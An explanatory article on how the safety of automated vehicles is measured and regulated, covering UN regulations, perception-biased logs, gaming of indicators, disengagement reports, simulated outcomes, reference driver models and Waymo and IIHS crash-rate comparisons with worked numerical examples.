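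Exposure, or how often a situation occurs, also affects the standard a system must meet. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. One published method fits a curve to each parameter of a scenario, such as a car's speed or the size of the gap, and treats 99% of the distribution as foreseeable. If a scenario has three independent parameters, each with its own 99% range, about 3% of real cases fall outside at least one range. Other methods drop the assumption of independence or model extreme values separately.

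Regulation 185, a newer UN regulation, covers fully driverless systems. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted it on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after release (UN News, 2026). According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers can therefore adapt their evidence to very different systems, but regulators have to judge whether the chosen measures support the safety case. The UN working group has already listed monitoring and safety case requirements among the parts that need amendment or improvement, according to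 GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

### When worse sensing looks safer

The car's own log is convenient for monitoring, but it comes from the same sensors and software that drive the car. If 20 close encounters occur and the perception software misses 5, the log contains 15. A car with perfect perception on the same streets would log all 20 and appear to have a third more close encounters. The five missed encounters are probably also more dangerous than average, because a car can't brake for someone it hasn't detected.

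Perception errors can also produce records of encounters that never happened. If two pedestrians are one metre apart and tracking software swaps their labels within a tenth of a second, each appears to jump sideways at 10 metres per second, perhaps into the car's path. Salah and colleagues note that research on risk indicators has largely not examined the errors in recorded paths. Software can do well on standard detection tests and still produce paths too unstable for counting conflicts.

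An independent sensor can show how many encounters the car misses. Suppose a roadside lidar records 16 close encounters at a junction, the car's log shows 15, and 12 appear in both. The car detected 12 of the lidar's 16, or 75%. If the car and the lidar miss encounters independently of each other, the true number is about 15 × 16 / 12 = 20.

Heavy rain or fog can degrade the roadside lidar and the car's lidar together, and if both miss an encounter, the estimate will be too low. Roadside sensors cover only the places where they are installed, so monitoring a whole fleet also requires reports from police, other drivers and the public.

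### Danger without a low time-to-collision

A car can illegally pass a stopped school bus without ever having a low time to collision (TTC). The bus is beside the car's path, the children may still be on the kerb, and the car doesn't need to brake. Perfect sensors and a stricter TTC threshold would not help, because the danger is that a child might step into the road.

Counting rule violations can reveal such cases. Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an alleged traffic violation by a self-driving car, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours (Inside Global Tech).

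These notices cover only violations that an officer observes. A company can check its own logs for many more, but if the software didn't recognise the school bus, the log may not show the violation. Cameras on the buses, like those in Austin, avoid this problem.

As in Austin, a fair rate also depends on how many stopped buses the cars met, and a per-mile figure might not reflect this. Companies should count each type of violation separately, since crossing a solid line to get around a parked truck may be much less dangerous than passing a bus that is loading.

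### Tuning a system to its score

An indicator can stop being informative once developers try to improve their score on it. California now collects data on hard braking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Suppose a regulator counts every deceleration above 5 m/s², and a developer limits braking to 4.9 m/s². A car travelling at 15 m/s starts braking 20 metres from a pedestrian. At 8 m/s² it would stop in about 14 metres. At 4.9 m/s² it hits the pedestrian at about 5.4 m/s, but the hard-braking count stays at zero.

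An automatic search that adjusts the software's settings to reduce hard braking may find the same solution without anyone intending it. Using several indicators helps if a change that improves one tends to worsen another. Here the regulator could also count collisions and very small gaps. A separate limit on each indicator prevents a large improvement in one from making up for a dangerous decline in another, which could happen if they were all added into a single score.

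Coverage scores can also make testing look more thorough than it is. De Gelder and colleagues describe a published measure that considers each continuous parameter separately. Suppose a scenario has ten possible speeds, ten gaps and ten braking rates. Ten tests can include every value once and score 100%, although they cover only 10 of the 1,000 combinations. They may miss the dangerous combination, perhaps a high speed with a small gap and hard braking.

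Reusing the same tests can also inflate a system's score. Suppose 20 versions of the software would each pass 90% of all possible scenarios, and a company tests them all on the same 100. If their results vary independently, the best version will typically pass about 95 by chance. On a new set of 100 scenarios, it would probably pass about 90. A company or regulator can guard against this by keeping some scenarios hidden from the developers and replacing them regularly.

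### Disengagement counts

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, moments when the automated mode switched off because the technology failed or a person had to take over for safety. An invented example shows how ranking companies by disengagements per test mile can mislead.

| Company | Suburbs | City centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 in 80,000 miles | 10 in 20,000 miles | 14 in 100,000 miles |
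| B | 1 in 40,000 miles | 20 in 60,000 miles | 21 in 100,000 miles |

Company B has a lower rate in both places, but a higher rate overall because it does more of its testing in the city centre.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat disengagement reports as an example of a general mistake, which is to read data collected for monitoring or compliance as a fair comparison of performance. They describe several mismatches between such data and the claims people base on them:

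- A disengagement is not the same thing as danger. A company whose safety drivers take over early will report more disengagements than one whose drivers wait, even if its testing is safer.
- A count means little without the number of opportunities for the event to occur.
- A result from one set of roads and conditions may not apply elsewhere.
- The company often decides what to record and controls the data needed to check it.

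Disengagement reports also left out the service most passengers use, because the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not require them for driving under deployment permits, which cover public service rather than testing.

California approved new rules on April 28, 2026 (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). They replace disengagement counts with reports of system failures that affect driving. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders wanted to avoid over-reporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The new reports should be more relevant, but ranking companies by them still requires comparable mileage and road conditions.

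Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators start with the claim they want to test, then specify the outcome, the exposure, the driving conditions, the comparison group and how the data were produced. For companies A and B, this would mean comparing suburbs with suburbs and city centres with city centres. Lin and colleagues have not tried the proposal on real data.

### Simulated outcomes

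A disengagement doesn't show what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Waymo's 2020 report *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* used simulation to estimate this. Over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, it counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred only in simulation.

Including simulated contacts was more informative than reporting only the real ones, because safety drivers had presumably prevented some crashes. But most of the total then depended on assumptions about how other people would have responded.

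Suppose a slower car cuts in 12 metres ahead with a closing speed of 8 m/s, and the safety driver brakes at once. In a simulation without that intervention, the self-driving car waits one second, then brakes at 6 m/s². If the other driver keeps a steady speed, the cars collide at 4 m/s. If the other driver accelerates at 1 m/s², the cars miss each other by a metre. Whether the event counts as a contact or a near miss therefore depends on how the other driver is assumed to behave.

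Developers can run each event with a range of plausible responses and report how often it ends in contact. They also need to test the simulator on real events with known outcomes. Those tests should include crashes, because a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic well can still get crashes badly wrong, as the simulated junctions in Leeds showed.

Simulations can also place a driving system in crashes that humans have had. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is unsurprising for many of these crashes, because a system that obeys speed limits and never drives drunk would not have started them. The second is a better test of how the system responds to other people's mistakes. Neither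 result can reveal new kinds of crash that a driving system might cause, because all the reconstructed crashes involved human drivers.

### Comparing a car with a model driver

Some crashes are unavoidable even for a good driver. To decide which ones, engineers use a reference driver model, such as the one Waymo applied to the Santa Monica collision. They can build and test such a model in five steps:

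1. They collect recordings of attentive drivers who met a sudden hazard.
2. They mark when the hazard became apparent and when the driver began to respond.
3. They fit a distribution to the delays, and add a typical response, such as how quickly the driver's braking builds up and how hard it gets.
4. They check the model's predictions against recordings that they did not use to build it.
5. They put the model driver in the self-driving car's position and compare the outcomes.

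Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". This driver is never drunk or distracted, so it is a stricter standard for reactions than the average human.

Small differences in the assumed delay can change the result. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead and every driver brakes at 7 m/s².

| Driver | Speed when the pedestrian appears | Delay before braking | Result |
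|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | 12 m/s | 0.3 s | Stops after 13.9 m |
| Faster model driver | 12 m/s | 0.6 s | Stops after 17.5 m |
| Slower model driver | 12 m/s | 0.8 s | Hits the pedestrian at 5.1 m/s |
| Slower model driver, more cautious approach | 10 m/s | 0.8 s | Stops after 15.1 m |

Engineers would call a collision here preventable if the delay were 0.6 seconds, but not if it were 0.8 seconds. The delay depends on a judgement about when the hazard became apparent. Reporting results for a range of delays would show how this judgement affects the conclusion.

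In the last row, a driver with slower reactions avoids the collision by approaching more slowly. Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica collision apparently left out this possibility.

The recordings used to build a model can also leave out this kind of caution. A driver who slows down early may never have to react suddenly, so a collection of sudden hazards doesn't include that drive. A fairer comparison would start earlier and let the model driver choose a speed based on the school, the parked cars and the time of day. To build that model, engineers would need to record how fast careful drivers approach similar places even when nothing happens.

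### Crash rates over long mileage

Counting real crashes avoids most of these assumptions, and Waymo has now driven far enough for the counts to be informative. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas without a human driver. Waymo compares its crash rate per million miles with that of human drivers.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
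|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The totals include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. The reduction was smallest for rear-end injury crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 of these, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. So even if Waymo's cars sometimes brake or stop unexpectedly, they have fewer such crashes overall than human drivers.

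The comparison group is everyone driving passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

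Sober, attentive drivers would be a safer comparison group, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo cites an insurance study in which one comparison group was newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those cars, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

The choice of units can also change the result. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles in the same distance, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company's figures count its own vehicles in crashes, so the second rate is the right comparison. Comparing them with the first rate would make a driving system look almost twice as bad as it is.

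Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, though it publishes the data behind them. In *Rise of the machines*, researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made a separate comparison (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies must report even very minor crashes, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the crashes involving highly automated vehicles definitely or possibly met this standard.

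On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow and call for better national data on crashes and mileage.

The San Francisco results show how much the choice of outcome and comparison can matter. The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate there was only 35% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, its largest reduction in the five areas. Both results favour Waymo, and both could be right because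 the studies cover different mileage and count different crashes. But they don't support a single figure for how much safer its cars are.

### Rare harms and new software

Waymo has still had so few serious crashes that chance could noticeably affect its estimated safety benefit. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, which is a reduction of about 95%. Because a count as small as 3 can vary a lot by chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, though even the low end would be a large benefit.

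Waymo doesn't report a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. If human drivers in these areas were involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would be expected to have 2.7 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. An equally dangerous system would have about a 7% chance of having none. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than the human rate, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles with no fatal crashes, or about 470 million with one.

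The results also exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and come from cities that get hardly any snow. They leave out crashes that involved no contact with the Waymo car, so if another driver swerved around a stopped robotaxi and hit a third car, that crash would not count. Police data on human drivers have a similar gap, but nobody knows whether it is the same size.

The most important problem for a company that updates its software often is that the published rates combine all past software versions. Suppose a new release doubles the rate of injury crashes. After 2 million miles, the company would expect about 3 such crashes instead of 1, a difference that could easily be chance. After 10 million miles, it would expect about 13 instead of 7, but adding those miles to the whole record would raise the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million. The school bus fault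 would not have affected the crash rate, because Waymo reported no collisions from it.

Waymo therefore decides whether a new release is safe enough by testing it against acceptance criteria beforehand, rather than by using past crash rates. It uses later crash data to check that process. As a result, the evidence for new software still comes largely from scenarios, simulations and indicators. Re-testing needs to include situations the update was not meant to change, since the release behind the school bus fault had altered how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After release, the company can track each version separately and look for changes in specific violations, which may show up long before a change in injuries.
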